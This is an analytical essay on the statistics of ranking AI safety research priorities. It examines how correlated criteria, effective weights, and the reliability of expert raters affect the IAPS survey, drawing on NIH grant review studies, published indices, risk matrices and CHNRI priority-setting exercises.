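Averaging promise scores by category is a partial check on counting entries. By our calculation, the three ranked areas under domain-specific evaluation have an average score of 19.85, the highest of any category. Multi-agent interactions come second with 17.45, and the science of evaluation third with 16.53. These averages show that respondents rated evaluation highly, regardless of how many entries it had. But the number of entries can't determine how much of a budget evaluation should get.

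Another problem is that category averages depend on how the categories are drawn. For example, "Multi-agent metrics and evaluations" is one of the six evaluation areas in the top ten, but it counts towards multi-agent interactions. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online display of expert ratings of AI risks, lets readers group the individual risks under broader domains or see only the average for each domain. O'Brien and colleagues publish the category of every area, so readers can use their table to compare individual areas with category averages in the same way.

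## What happens when criteria are correlated

A set of criteria can count one quality several times, just as a list can count one topic several times by dividing it into several entries. A possible sign of this is that options rated high on one criterion also tend to be rated high on another. The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive when two sets of ratings tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

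Correlation can also be harmless. What a funder should do about it depends on its cause.

### Why ratings rise and fall together

Sometimes criteria are correlated because the qualities they measure tend to occur together. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* found a correlation of 0.63 between reviewers' scores for an applicant's mentor and for the research environment. A likely reason is that strong mentors tend to work at strong institutions. Both scores can then be accurate, and neither is redundant if a good mentor and a good laboratory each help the applicant.

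Criteria can also be correlated because their definitions overlap, and neglectedness is the best-known example. A problem may still be important because nobody has worked on it, and it may be tractable because nobody has tried the obvious approaches. A rater who has noticed only that a problem is neglected could therefore raise its scores for importance, tractability and neglectedness.

Scoring correlated criteria separately can produce a large error. Suppose two problems are alike except that one receives a tenth as much money as the other. With logarithmic returns, the neglected problem should lead by two points on the 80,000 Hours scale, where two points stand for a factor of 10. If the rater also gives it one more point for importance, because it remains unsolved, and two more for tractability, because the easy gains remain, it leads by five points. By these scores, a dollar does about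 316 times as much good there, when the true figure is 10.

To avoid this, raters can judge each criterion as if the options were equal on the others. They would ask how important a problem would be if nobody were working on it, and how tractable it is compared with equally neglected problems. They have to do this for every option, or the scores will not be comparable.

Crowding could also have affected both ratings in the IAPS survey. A respondent might doubt that another $10 million would achieve much in a well-funded area, and might also rate the area's importance low because they expect others to solve its problems.

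The remaining cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an option affects its ratings on every criterion. A reviewer who admires a famous laboratory may rate its plans as more important and more feasible than identical plans from an unknown one. Adding more criteria doesn't help, because each new rating reflects the same impression.

### Criterion scores in NIH grant review

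Some of the best evidence on how criterion scores behave comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. From 2009 until January 2025, its reviewers scored each application on five criteria, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and also gave it a score for overall impact. NIH had no formula for the overall score and told reviewers to weigh the criteria as they saw fit.

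*How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analysed 123,707 applications for NIH's main research grant. Scores on any two criteria had a correlation between 0.55 and 0.75. The table shows how each criterion was related to the final overall score, which runs from 10 to 90. Only the 71,651 applications that panels discussed have an overall score.

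| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Change in overall score per point, with the other criteria held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.84 | 7.6 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Environment | 0.44 | −0.2 |

Environment correlated moderately with the overall score, but only because applications from good institutions also tended to score well on the other criteria. When two applications had the same scores on everything else, the one with the better environment tended to have a very slightly worse overall score.

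A halo effect would produce high correlations between criteria, but high correlations don't prove there is one, since good investigators may also work at good institutions and write better plans. Eblen and colleagues couldn't test whether each reviewer's ratings on different criteria were correlated, because they had average ratings for each application that weren't linked to individual reviewers.

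An experiment can come closer to identifying the cause. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) had reviewers assess 1,200 applications both in the standard format and with applicants' identities redacted. Of these, 400 came from Black investigators, 400 were matched applications from white investigators, and 400 were chosen at random from white investigators. Slides in the University of Kentucky's *NIH simplified review framework* summarise the result as suggesting that "halo effects benefit white investigators". Redaction made it harder, but not impossible, for reviewers to identify applicants, so the experiment may understate how much identity matters.

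People sometimes recommend scoring by criterion to reduce bias, because it directs attention to merit. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, tested whether bias could enter later, when reviewers combine the criteria. They compared 890 applications from Black investigators with 1,676 matched applications from white investigators. Reviewers combined the scores slightly differently for the two groups, but the total effect was negligible. The gap in preliminary overall scores was already present in the criterion scores.

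In Eblen and colleagues' data, Black applicants had worse average scores than white applicants on all five criteria, so no weighted sum with positive weights could have closed the gap. This doesn't show how much of the gap was due to bias.

NIH (2023) announced simpler criteria, citing concerns that reputation had too much influence on reviews. For applications due from 25 January 2025, reviewers give one score for importance, which covers significance and innovation, and another for rigour and feasibility, which covers approach. They no longer score investigators and environment, but say whether the expertise and resources are appropriate for the project or identify what is missing.

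The change combines two pairs of criteria that were closely correlated in the older data, significance with innovation (0.72) and investigators with environment (0.75). If NIH had been adding five equally weighted scores, the change would have removed the 40% of the total weight carried by investigators and environment, the two criteria most exposed to reputation. But reviewers still choose the overall score themselves and consider all three factors, so a famous name can still affect it.

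In *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026) used applications from 2014 to 2016 to estimate what the change might do. Panels had discussed 56.4% of the white investigators' proposals in the sample and 43.9% of the Black investigators'. The researchers converted the old investigator and environment scores to pass or fail, under two opposite assumptions about how criterion scores relate to the overall score. With cut-offs based on NIH's historical discussion rates, the gap did not change substantially under either assumption. This was a thought experiment about one kind of disparity, and it does not show whether the new system reduces the advantage of famous laboratories.

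### How to calculate effective weights

The weight an analyst gives a criterion can differ greatly from its influence on the ranking, which also depends on how much its ratings vary and how they correlate with ratings on the other criteria.

A criterion's effective weight is the share of the differences between final scores that it accounts for. Let *y* be a weighted sum, *x* the ratings on one criterion and *w* the weight on it. Then

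effective weight = covariance of *wx* with *y* ÷ variance of *y*.

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and covariance measures how much two sets vary together. The weighted ratings add up to the score, so their covariances with the score add up to the score's variance. Each criterion's effective weight is its covariance divided by that variance, so the effective weights add up to 1.

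*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration. The dean standardises each criterion to a variance of 1 and weights all three equally. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both.

The sum of the three ratings has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1 + (2 × 0.7) = 4.4. The sum has a covariance of 1 with the publications rating and 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 with each of the other two.

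| Criterion | Stated weight | Squared correlation with the score | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 33.3% | 1² ÷ 4.4 = 0.227 | 1 ÷ 4.4 = 22.7% |
| Teaching | 33.3% | 1.7² ÷ 4.4 = 0.657 | 1.7 ÷ 4.4 = 38.6% |
| Administration | 33.3% | 1.7² ÷ 4.4 = 0.657 | 1.7 ÷ 4.4 = 38.6% |

Paruolo and colleagues prefer the squared correlation, and conclude from it that the dean values teaching about three times as much as publications. By effective weight, the ratio is only 1.7. The squared correlation shows how well a criterion predicts the final score, including any predictive power that comes from its correlation with other criteria. That is why the three squared correlations add up to more than 1 (1.54), and why even a criterion with no weight can have a high one. For instance, the NIH environment score has a squared correlation of 0.19 with the overall score, although reviewers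 gave it almost no weight.

Effective weights are better for dividing up credit, but Paruolo and colleagues point out that they can be negative, which makes no sense as a share. A criterion's effective weight is negative when the criterion has a small weight and a strong negative correlation with the rest of the score.

### Six published indices

Paruolo and colleagues compared the stated weights of criteria with their actual influence in six well-known indices. They measured a criterion's influence by how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that criterion were held fixed. This equals the squared correlation between the criterion and the index when their relationship is linear. For the last column, each criterion's weight and influence are divided by those of the most heavily weighted criterion. The column gives the largest difference between these two ratios in each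 index, so 0 would be a perfect match.

| Index | Stated weights | Fall in variance if one criterion is fixed | Largest mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Equal thirds | 84% to 90% | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Equal fifths | 50% to 76% | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 10% or 20% | 65% to 88% | 0.36 |
| *Times Higher Education* university ranking, 2008 | 5% to 40% | 12% to 81% | 0.42 |
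| Human Development Index, 2009 | 11% to 33% | 78% to 84% | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 1/7 or 2/7 | 4% to 64% | 0.91 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, income had three times the weight of school enrolment but almost the same influence. Correlations between the four indicators ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, so they ranked countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues called the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the 2010 version, the components' influence closely matched their stated weights. A simple average of the same three components would have been just as balanced, so the switch to a geometric mean does not explain the match.

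Negative correlations caused the worst mismatch between weight and influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World". Holding the first constant would remove about two-thirds of the variance in the index, but holding the second constant would remove less than a tenth. Countries that did well on "Sustainable World" tended to do badly on the rest of the index, so its effect on the total mostly cancelled out.

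### Correlation in the IAPS ratings

We calculated the following figures from the average ratings of the 76 ranked areas in the IAPS survey. Importance and tractability have a correlation of about 0.51. Importance also varies more, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.66 against 0.49 for tractability. Writing *s* for the standard deviations, the effective weight of importance in an equal-weight sum is

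(*s*ᵢ² + *r* *s*ᵢ*s*ₜ) ÷ (*s*ᵢ² + *s*ₜ² + 2*r* *s*ᵢ*s*ₜ) = (0.436 + 0.165) ÷ (0.436 + 0.240 + 0.330) ≈ 0.60.

Importance therefore accounts for about 60% of the variance and tractability for 40%. This imbalance comes entirely from the larger spread of the importance ratings, because two criteria with equal weights and equal spreads each have an effective weight of 50%, whatever their correlation. If importance and tractability were uncorrelated, importance would account for 64%.

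A 60:40 split isn't necessarily a mistake, since respondents may have seen larger differences in importance than in tractability. An analyst could force an even split by dividing each rating by its standard deviation, but a point of tractability would then count as much as 1.35 points of importance, and nobody has argued for that ratio.

The published averages can't show why the two criteria are correlated. The qualities may really go together, for example if research on a well-understood danger is both valuable and easy to advance. The definitions may also overlap, because both involve crowding. A halo effect is possible too, since the same people rated both criteria and O'Brien and colleagues put the two questions one after the other on the form. Generous raters could also produce a correlation. Most areas had only a few raters, so an area whose raters tend to agree with every statement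 would get high averages on both criteria.

O'Brien and colleagues could use the individual answers to investigate the correlation, by comparing one respondent's importance rating for an area with a different respondent's tractability rating for it. If the correlation disappeared, halo effects and generous raters would be the likely explanation. If it persisted, the cause would have to be something the respondents shared, such as knowledge of the area, their reading of the questions or the area's reputation. Researchers could also have a different group rate each criterion, as Gekker and colleagues did for importance and effort in their AI security ranking.

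### When the weights matter most

Positive correlation can hide double counting, but it also makes the choice of weights less important. Suppose two funders rate the same options on importance and tractability, both standardised. One weights importance at 70% and tractability at 30%, while the other does the reverse. We calculated how often they would disagree about which of two randomly chosen options is better, assuming normally distributed ratings.

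| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the funders' scores | Pairs they put in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 0 | 0.72 | 24% |
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 39% |
| −0.8 | −0.18 | 56% |

The IAPS correlation of 0.51 helps explain why adding the ratings produces almost the same list as multiplying them. But this agreement is weak evidence that the list is right, because a halo effect would also produce it. If respondents had rated each area by how much they liked it, and given the same rating on both criteria, every reasonable formula would produce the same order.

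The correlation also gives less protection to a funder choosing from a shortlist, because a shortlist leaves out areas that are poor on both criteria but can include areas that are excellent on one and only fair on the other. Among the top 19 areas in the IAPS table, we calculate a correlation of −0.24. Without one area, on how language models reason, it is 0.07. Either way, the funder can't assume that whichever of these 19 areas scores higher on one criterion will also score higher on the other.

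Some lists start with criteria that are negatively correlated. Irregular noted that many of the most important projects in the AI security ranking are also among the hardest. A funder using that list therefore has to think much more carefully about how to trade importance against effort.

### Why a risk matrix can do worse than chance

Cox's finding that random ranking can beat a risk matrix depends on a negative correlation between frequency and severity. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the construction behind it. The true risk is frequency × severity, and the two are linked by

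frequency = *z* − severity.

The matrix divides each scale into low and high. It labels a hazard high risk if both values are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the dividing line is 0.5, and *z* is 0.75.

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix label | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| Moderate on both | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
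| Common and mild | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Severity and frequency have the same sum for every hazard here, so their product, the true risk, is largest when the two are closest. The matrix labels those hazards low. Every low hazard has a true risk above 0.125, and no medium hazard does. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of a low and a medium hazard in the wrong order, while coin flips would rank about half of them correctly.

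This failure depends on where the dividing lines fall as well as on the negative correlation. For example, if *z* is 1.25 and neither value can exceed 1, the balanced hazards are above 0.5 on both scales. The matrix correctly labels them high, since they have the largest true risks.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox's view that negative correlation "may be common", because many risk lists mix rare disasters with frequent small losses. Vatanpour and colleagues add that successful risk management makes serious hazards rarer, which would create a negative correlation.

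Researchers used Canadian data to test whether a risk matrix would misrank 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, yet the matrix put no infection in a higher category than one with a greater calculated risk. Misrankings appeared only when the researchers added four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. The matrix labelled two of these medium, although their risks were 0.21 and 0.50, and labelled a real virus low, although its estimated risk was 10. The matrix used logarithmic scales, which suit multiplication much better than equal steps do. The researchers concluded that the theoretical concern was valid but had limited practical effect in this case.

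*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues that ordinal levels are too coarse for analysts to detect or correct such correlations. This overstates the difficulty of detecting them, since a rank correlation needs only the order of the ratings. Correcting them is harder because it requires knowing how the real frequencies and severities vary together, which ordinal ratings don't show.

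### Fixing each criterion's share in advance

Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, propose a formula that removes the effect of correlation on each criterion's influence. The analyst standardises the ratings and decides how strongly each criterion should correlate with the final score, relative to the others. The weights are then

weights = *R*⁻¹*W*,

where *W* lists the target correlations and *R*⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of correlations between the criteria. The influence they measure is the squared correlation, so an analyst who wants one criterion to have four times the influence of another should give it a target twice as large.

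Beauducel and Kock ran a simulation with five criteria, two of which were meant to have four times the influence of the other three. An ordinary weighted sum produced this ratio when all the correlations between criteria were nearly equal, but not when they varied widely. The new formula produced it every time.

With equal targets, the formula assigns 46% of the weight in the dean's ratings to publications and 27% each to teaching and administration. All three criteria then have a squared correlation of 0.46 with the score, but their effective weights are 46%, 27% and 27%. Equal effective weights would require weights of about 40%, 30% and 30%, so the dean has to decide what "equal influence" means before correcting the weights.

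The formula can also produce negative weights. For two criteria, the weights are proportional to

*W*ᵢ − *rW*ₜ for importance and *W*ₜ − *rW*ᵢ for tractability.

The weight on tractability is negative whenever *W*ₜ ÷ *W*ᵢ is less than *r*. Suppose a funder using the IAPS ratings wants importance to have nine times the influence of tractability. The targets *W*ᵢ and *W*ₜ are 3 and 1, the square roots of 9 and 1, so the weights are 3 − 0.51 = 2.49 for importance and 1 − 1.53 = −0.53 for tractability. If two areas were equally important, the funder would rank the less tractable one higher.

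This happens because importance and tractability are correlated at 0.51, so even a ranking by importance alone would have a squared correlation of 0.26 with tractability. The formula can get below that level only by penalising areas for being tractable. With these data, it does so for any target that gives tractability less than about 21% of the combined influence.

Setting equal targets for each criterion's influence is safe with two criteria but not with three. Suppose feasibility has a correlation of 0.8 with both importance and team quality, which have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. To give all three the same influence, the formula adds importance and team quality and subtracts feasibility. Each criterion then has the same squared correlation with the score, 0.6, but interventions lose points for being feasible.

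Paruolo and colleagues had derived equivalent weights in 2011 and treated a negative weight as a sign that the stated targets were unattainable. Of the five indices in their study that used weighted sums, all but the Sustainable Society Index would have needed negative weights to give their criteria the stated importance.

The correction also brings back rank reversal. The correlations depend on which options are on the list, so adding a hopeless proposal changes the weights and can reverse the order of two others.

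### When correlated criteria need no correction

The weights in a sum set how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another, so Paruolo and colleagues use the ratio of two weights to infer how important an index's designers meant one criterion to be relative to the other. If the weights already express what the funder values, correlation is no reason to change them.

Suppose a funder rates projects by how many deaths they would prevent from accidents, cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. The three estimates vary equally, and no death is counted twice. The cyberattack and pathogen estimates have a correlation of 0.7, so projects that prevent more deaths from one tend to prevent more from the other. The funder should add the three numbers. Beauducel and Kock's formula with equal targets would give a death from a cyberattack or a pathogen 0.59 times the weight of a death from an accident,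 only because of which other projects were on the list.

If some deaths appear in two of the estimates, however, for example because a cyberattack on a laboratory would release a pathogen, the funder should count each of those deaths once. Lowering the weights would be a poor substitute, because it would penalise a project with no double-counted deaths as heavily as one whose deaths were all counted twice.

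## How far expert raters agree

The calculations so far have taken the experts' ratings as given, but another group of experts would have given different ones. Most of the evidence on how far experts agree comes from grant review, where specialists score proposals on criteria much like importance and tractability.

### From one rater to an average

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the things rated and not between raters. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It treats each rating as an overall average, plus an amount specific to the intervention, plus an error that covers everything else, such as the rater's strictness or reading of the question. If τ² is the variance of the amounts specific to each intervention and σ² is the variance of the errors, the reliability of a single rater is

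*r* = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

This is also the correlation between two raters' scores for the same interventions. Averaging *k* raters whose errors are independent divides the error variance by *k*, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or 0.56. With 16 raters it is 4.8 ÷ 5.5, or 0.87, and reaching 0.9 takes 21. The first few raters raise reliability the most, and it takes many raters to make up for low single-rater reliability.

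| Reliability of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 16 raters | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 21 |

### Grant reviewers

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They replicated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Part of the disagreement came from how reviewers used the scale. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was consistent in turning the number of weaknesses into a score, but that different reviewers did this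 differently.

Discussion moved reviewers towards the scores of others on their panel, but different panels still reached different scores. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After the panels had met, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

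Erosheva, Martinková and Lee replied in *When zero may not be zero* (2021) that the 25 applications were too alike for a fair test. NIH had funded all of them on the first or second submission, which puts them in roughly the top 18%. Reliability is a ratio, so it falls towards zero if the differences between applications shrink and the errors stay the same size. With only two or three ratings per application, the standard estimate can also be exactly zero when the true reliability is higher.

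Erosheva and her co-authors then analysed 2,076 NIH applications from the full range of quality. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer's ratings and 0.61 for the average of three reviewers. The figures were very similar for 72 applications to another agency, at 0.37 and 0.64. But when they kept only the best-rated NIH applications, the estimated reliability was exactly zero for any group smaller than the top 69%.

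That last result exaggerates the effect, because they chose the best applications using the same ratings whose agreement they then measured. An application that happens to get three generous reviewers gets into the top group, and its luck counts as quality. We calculate that if new reviewers scored the top half, a single reviewer's reliability would be about 0.24, assuming normal distributions and errors of constant size. For the top 18%, it would be between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on how accurately the first reviewers had picked them. The confidence interval for Pier and colleagues' estimate runs from 0 to 0.14, so a narrow range of quality among the applications could explain their result, but only if the original selection was very accurate.

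Experts can separate strong proposals from weak ones fairly well, but they are much worse at ordering the strong ones. A funder's shortlist of AI safety interventions also covers a narrow range of quality, so experts may have the same trouble ordering it.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, collected far more reviews per proposal (about 26). They recruited 412 scientists to assess 48 NIH proposals, half of which had won funding at the first attempt and half only after revision. With three reviewers per proposal, ratings of overall impact had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. These proposals also covered a limited range of quality, since NIH eventually funded all of them.

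The figures for separate criteria matter more for scored lists. Reviewers agreed least about significance, the NIH criterion closest to importance. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on it would take 17 reviewers if only the order mattered and 21 if the scores themselves did. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.2 for five reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they can count a scientist's papers and past grants. Forscher and colleagues point out that shortcuts like this can be reliable without being valid.

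*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, is more encouraging. It analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. A single reviewer's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The funders averaged scores from three to five reviewers, and these averages had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

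Reliability can be low even when reviewers give similar scores, as they did at one of these funders, the Foundation Dam. Its reviewers were on average only 0.54 points from an application's mean score, on a scale from 1 to 7. That was the smallest gap of the four funders, yet Dam also had the lowest reliability, because its applications got such similar scores that even small disagreements between reviewers were large compared with the differences between applications.

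Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked specialists disagreed with each other about 15% more than general panel members did, though they had expected the specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice more to argue about, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Either way, recruiting raters for their expertise, as most AI safety surveys do, does not guarantee agreement.

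Some funders report much higher agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found generally very high agreement among reviewers for a European fellowship scheme, even before they met to discuss their scores. The researchers suggest that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. That would explain why the scores were close together, but a narrow range of scores should make reliability worse, so the result is a reason not to assume that one field's figures apply to others.

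### Journals and conferences

Journal reviewers agree with each other about as much as grant reviewers do. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average inter-rater reliability of 0.34. Agreement tended to be lower in studies with more manuscripts, so the true average may be below 0.34.

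In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 43. More than half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. If the committees had chosen at random, that share would have been more than three-quarters, so they did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the papers accepted by one were again rejected by the other.

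These reviewers come from the same field as most of the IAPS respondents, but they had complete papers to read, while the IAPS respondents had a sentence or two describing each research area.

### How many scorers a stable ranking needs

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method is the closest parallel to a scored list of AI safety research. Organisers collect research ideas from specialists and ask a large group to judge each idea on several criteria. A "yes" counts as 1, a "no" as 0 and an informed but undecided answer as 0.5. Scorers leave a blank if they don't know enough to answer. According to *Research priorities to address the global burden of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, the World Health Organization, UNICEF, national governments and private funders have used the method in over 100 studies.

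*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* recounts a common criticism that another group of experts would rank the ideas quite differently. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens tested this in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (2016), with the scores that 91 experts had given to 205 ideas for research on newborn health. The five criteria were whether a study could answer the question ethically, whether the results could lead to an effective intervention, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent and whether it would reach the most vulnerable.

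They drew 1,000 random samples of each size from the 91 experts, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the whole group's. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about two.

| Scorers in the sample | Typical overlap with the full group's top 20 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

The order of all 205 ideas stabilized with fewer scorers than the top 20 did. The order from 45 scorers typically had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full group's. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that 45 to 55 experts are enough. Later exercises have relied on this kind of result. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, for example, had 42 scorers and cites a threshold of 40 to justify calling its rankings stable.

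The test is somewhat too easy. Every sample came from the same 91 people whose ranking it had to match, so sampling error in that ranking didn't lower the measured agreement. We calculate that a new group of 55 would match only 12 to 14 of the original 91's top 20, about as many as the study's samples of 34 did. Yoshida and colleagues also had data from only one exercise.

Most of the IAPS survey's 53 respondents never saw most of the list, although their total number seems to meet the CHNRI standard. By contrast, all 91 CHNRI experts could score every idea. Of the 76 ranked IAPS areas, 37 had five or fewer importance ratings, and 29 of those had three or four. The most-rated area had 16, about the size of the smallest samples that Yoshida and colleagues tried.

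### Where the IAPS respondents agreed

O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of the ratings for the areas where raters agreed most and least. These are the five areas at each end, ordered by the average of their two variances.

| Research area | Raters | Variance, importance | Variance, tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most agreement** | | | |
| Detecting and addressing previously unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
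| Multi-agent security | 6–7 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14–15 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | 9 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| **Least agreement** | | | |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 2.63 | 2.97 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 2.95 | 2.17 |
| Datacenter security | 7 | 2.14 | 2.29 |
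| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 5 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 7 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

If respondents had picked answers at random from the five options, the expected variance would be 2. The areas at the bottom of the table have variances of about 2 or higher.

Experts were split on "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which has an average importance of 3.92. Most think it is very important, but a minority think it isn't important. Only two sets of twelve answers fit the published average and variance, and neither includes a neutral answer. Either eight people strongly agreed that the area was important, three disagreed and one strongly disagreed, or seven strongly agreed, two agreed, one disagreed and two strongly disagreed. The area ranks 45th, but the split would be worth investigating before the ranking.

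The five areas with the most agreement are all among the fifteen with the highest promise scores. High averages limit how much ratings can vary, but not enough to explain this agreement. For example, the importance ratings for latent capabilities averaged 4.38, but their variance could still have been above 2 if raters had split between the two ends of the scale. So the agreement is real, at least among the 16 people who chose to rate that area.

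The ranking's reliability depends on how far apart the areas' average ratings are as well as on the variance within each area, so low variance alone doesn't show that the ranking is reliable. O'Brien and colleagues don't report an intraclass correlation, and the published variances cover too few areas to calculate one. But we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the typical variance within an area is 1, which lies between the two groups in the table. Given how many people rated each area and how much the averages differ, we calculate a reliability of about 0.6 for the importance averages and 0.2 for the tractability averages. With a typical variance of 0.7, the reliabilities would be 0.7 and 0.45. The tractability averages are less reliable because they are closer together, so more of the differences between them could be noise.

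### Consensus in the 2026 Delphi study

The Delphi study of AI risks asked experts how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, are to each risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts a consensus when at least 90% of answers are within one point of the median and more than 60% are exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of group and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", and on 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

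The scale could produce much of this contrast. For example, experts' opinions might always have a standard deviation of one point, with each expert picking the nearest answer from 1 to 5. If opinions centre on 3, only 38% of experts pick 3 and 87% pick 2, 3 or 4, so there is no consensus. If opinions centre on 5, experts whose opinions are above 5 also have to answer 5. Then 69% pick 5 and 93% pick 4 or 5, which counts as consensus although their opinions differ just as much.

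Grant reviewers show a similar pattern, which also depends on the measure. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* tested how often pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They did so for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. However, their scores differed more on the poorer applications. Two reviewers can score a proposal differently, for example as "fair" and "deficient", and still agree that it should not be funded.

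The Delphi experts saw one another's answers between rounds, which can clear up misunderstandings but means their final answers weren't independent. The NIH panels show that a group can converge without moving closer to other groups. The 81% also doesn't measure agreement on which risks are worst, because the researchers didn't apply the consensus rule to severity, where experts gave probabilities instead of single answers. When every expert picked three top concerns from the whole list, only 27% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

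The study distinguishes disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Better evidence could settle who is exposed to a risk, since that is mostly a factual question, but more data won't make the experts agree on who should be responsible, which depends largely on values. Averaging their ratings treats both kinds of disagreement as random error.

### When different people rate different items

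When raters choose what to rate, a generous group can raise the scores of its whole field and move it up the ranking. If everyone rates every intervention, a generous rater raises all the scores by about the same amount, which barely changes the order. The IAPS respondents chose which categories to rate. The Delphi experts did the same when they rated severity, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

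The multi-agent category shows how much this could matter. Its six areas all rank between 7th and 18th, with four to seven ratings each. O'Brien and colleagues take these ranks as a sign of growing concern about systems of interacting AI agents, and they may be right. But if the people who chose this category were half a point more generous on both criteria than other respondents, correcting for that would, by our calculation, move the six areas to between 28th and 47th.

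Nobody knows whether they were that generous, but gaps of this size do occur. In the CHNRI exercise, the median total score was 72 out of 100 among experts in low- and middle-income countries and 57 among those in high-income countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, that would be a gap of 0.6 points. It was widest for the criteria that call for the most judgement:

| Criterion | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
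|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 74 | 81 |
| Effectiveness | 66 | 76 |
| Deliverability | 65 | 77 |
| Maximum impact | 32 | 54 |
| Equity | 48 | 72 |

The two groups also had only eight ideas in common in their top 20s, while we would expect two random groups of the same sizes to share about 12. Researchers and non-researchers, whose scores were much closer to each other, shared ten.

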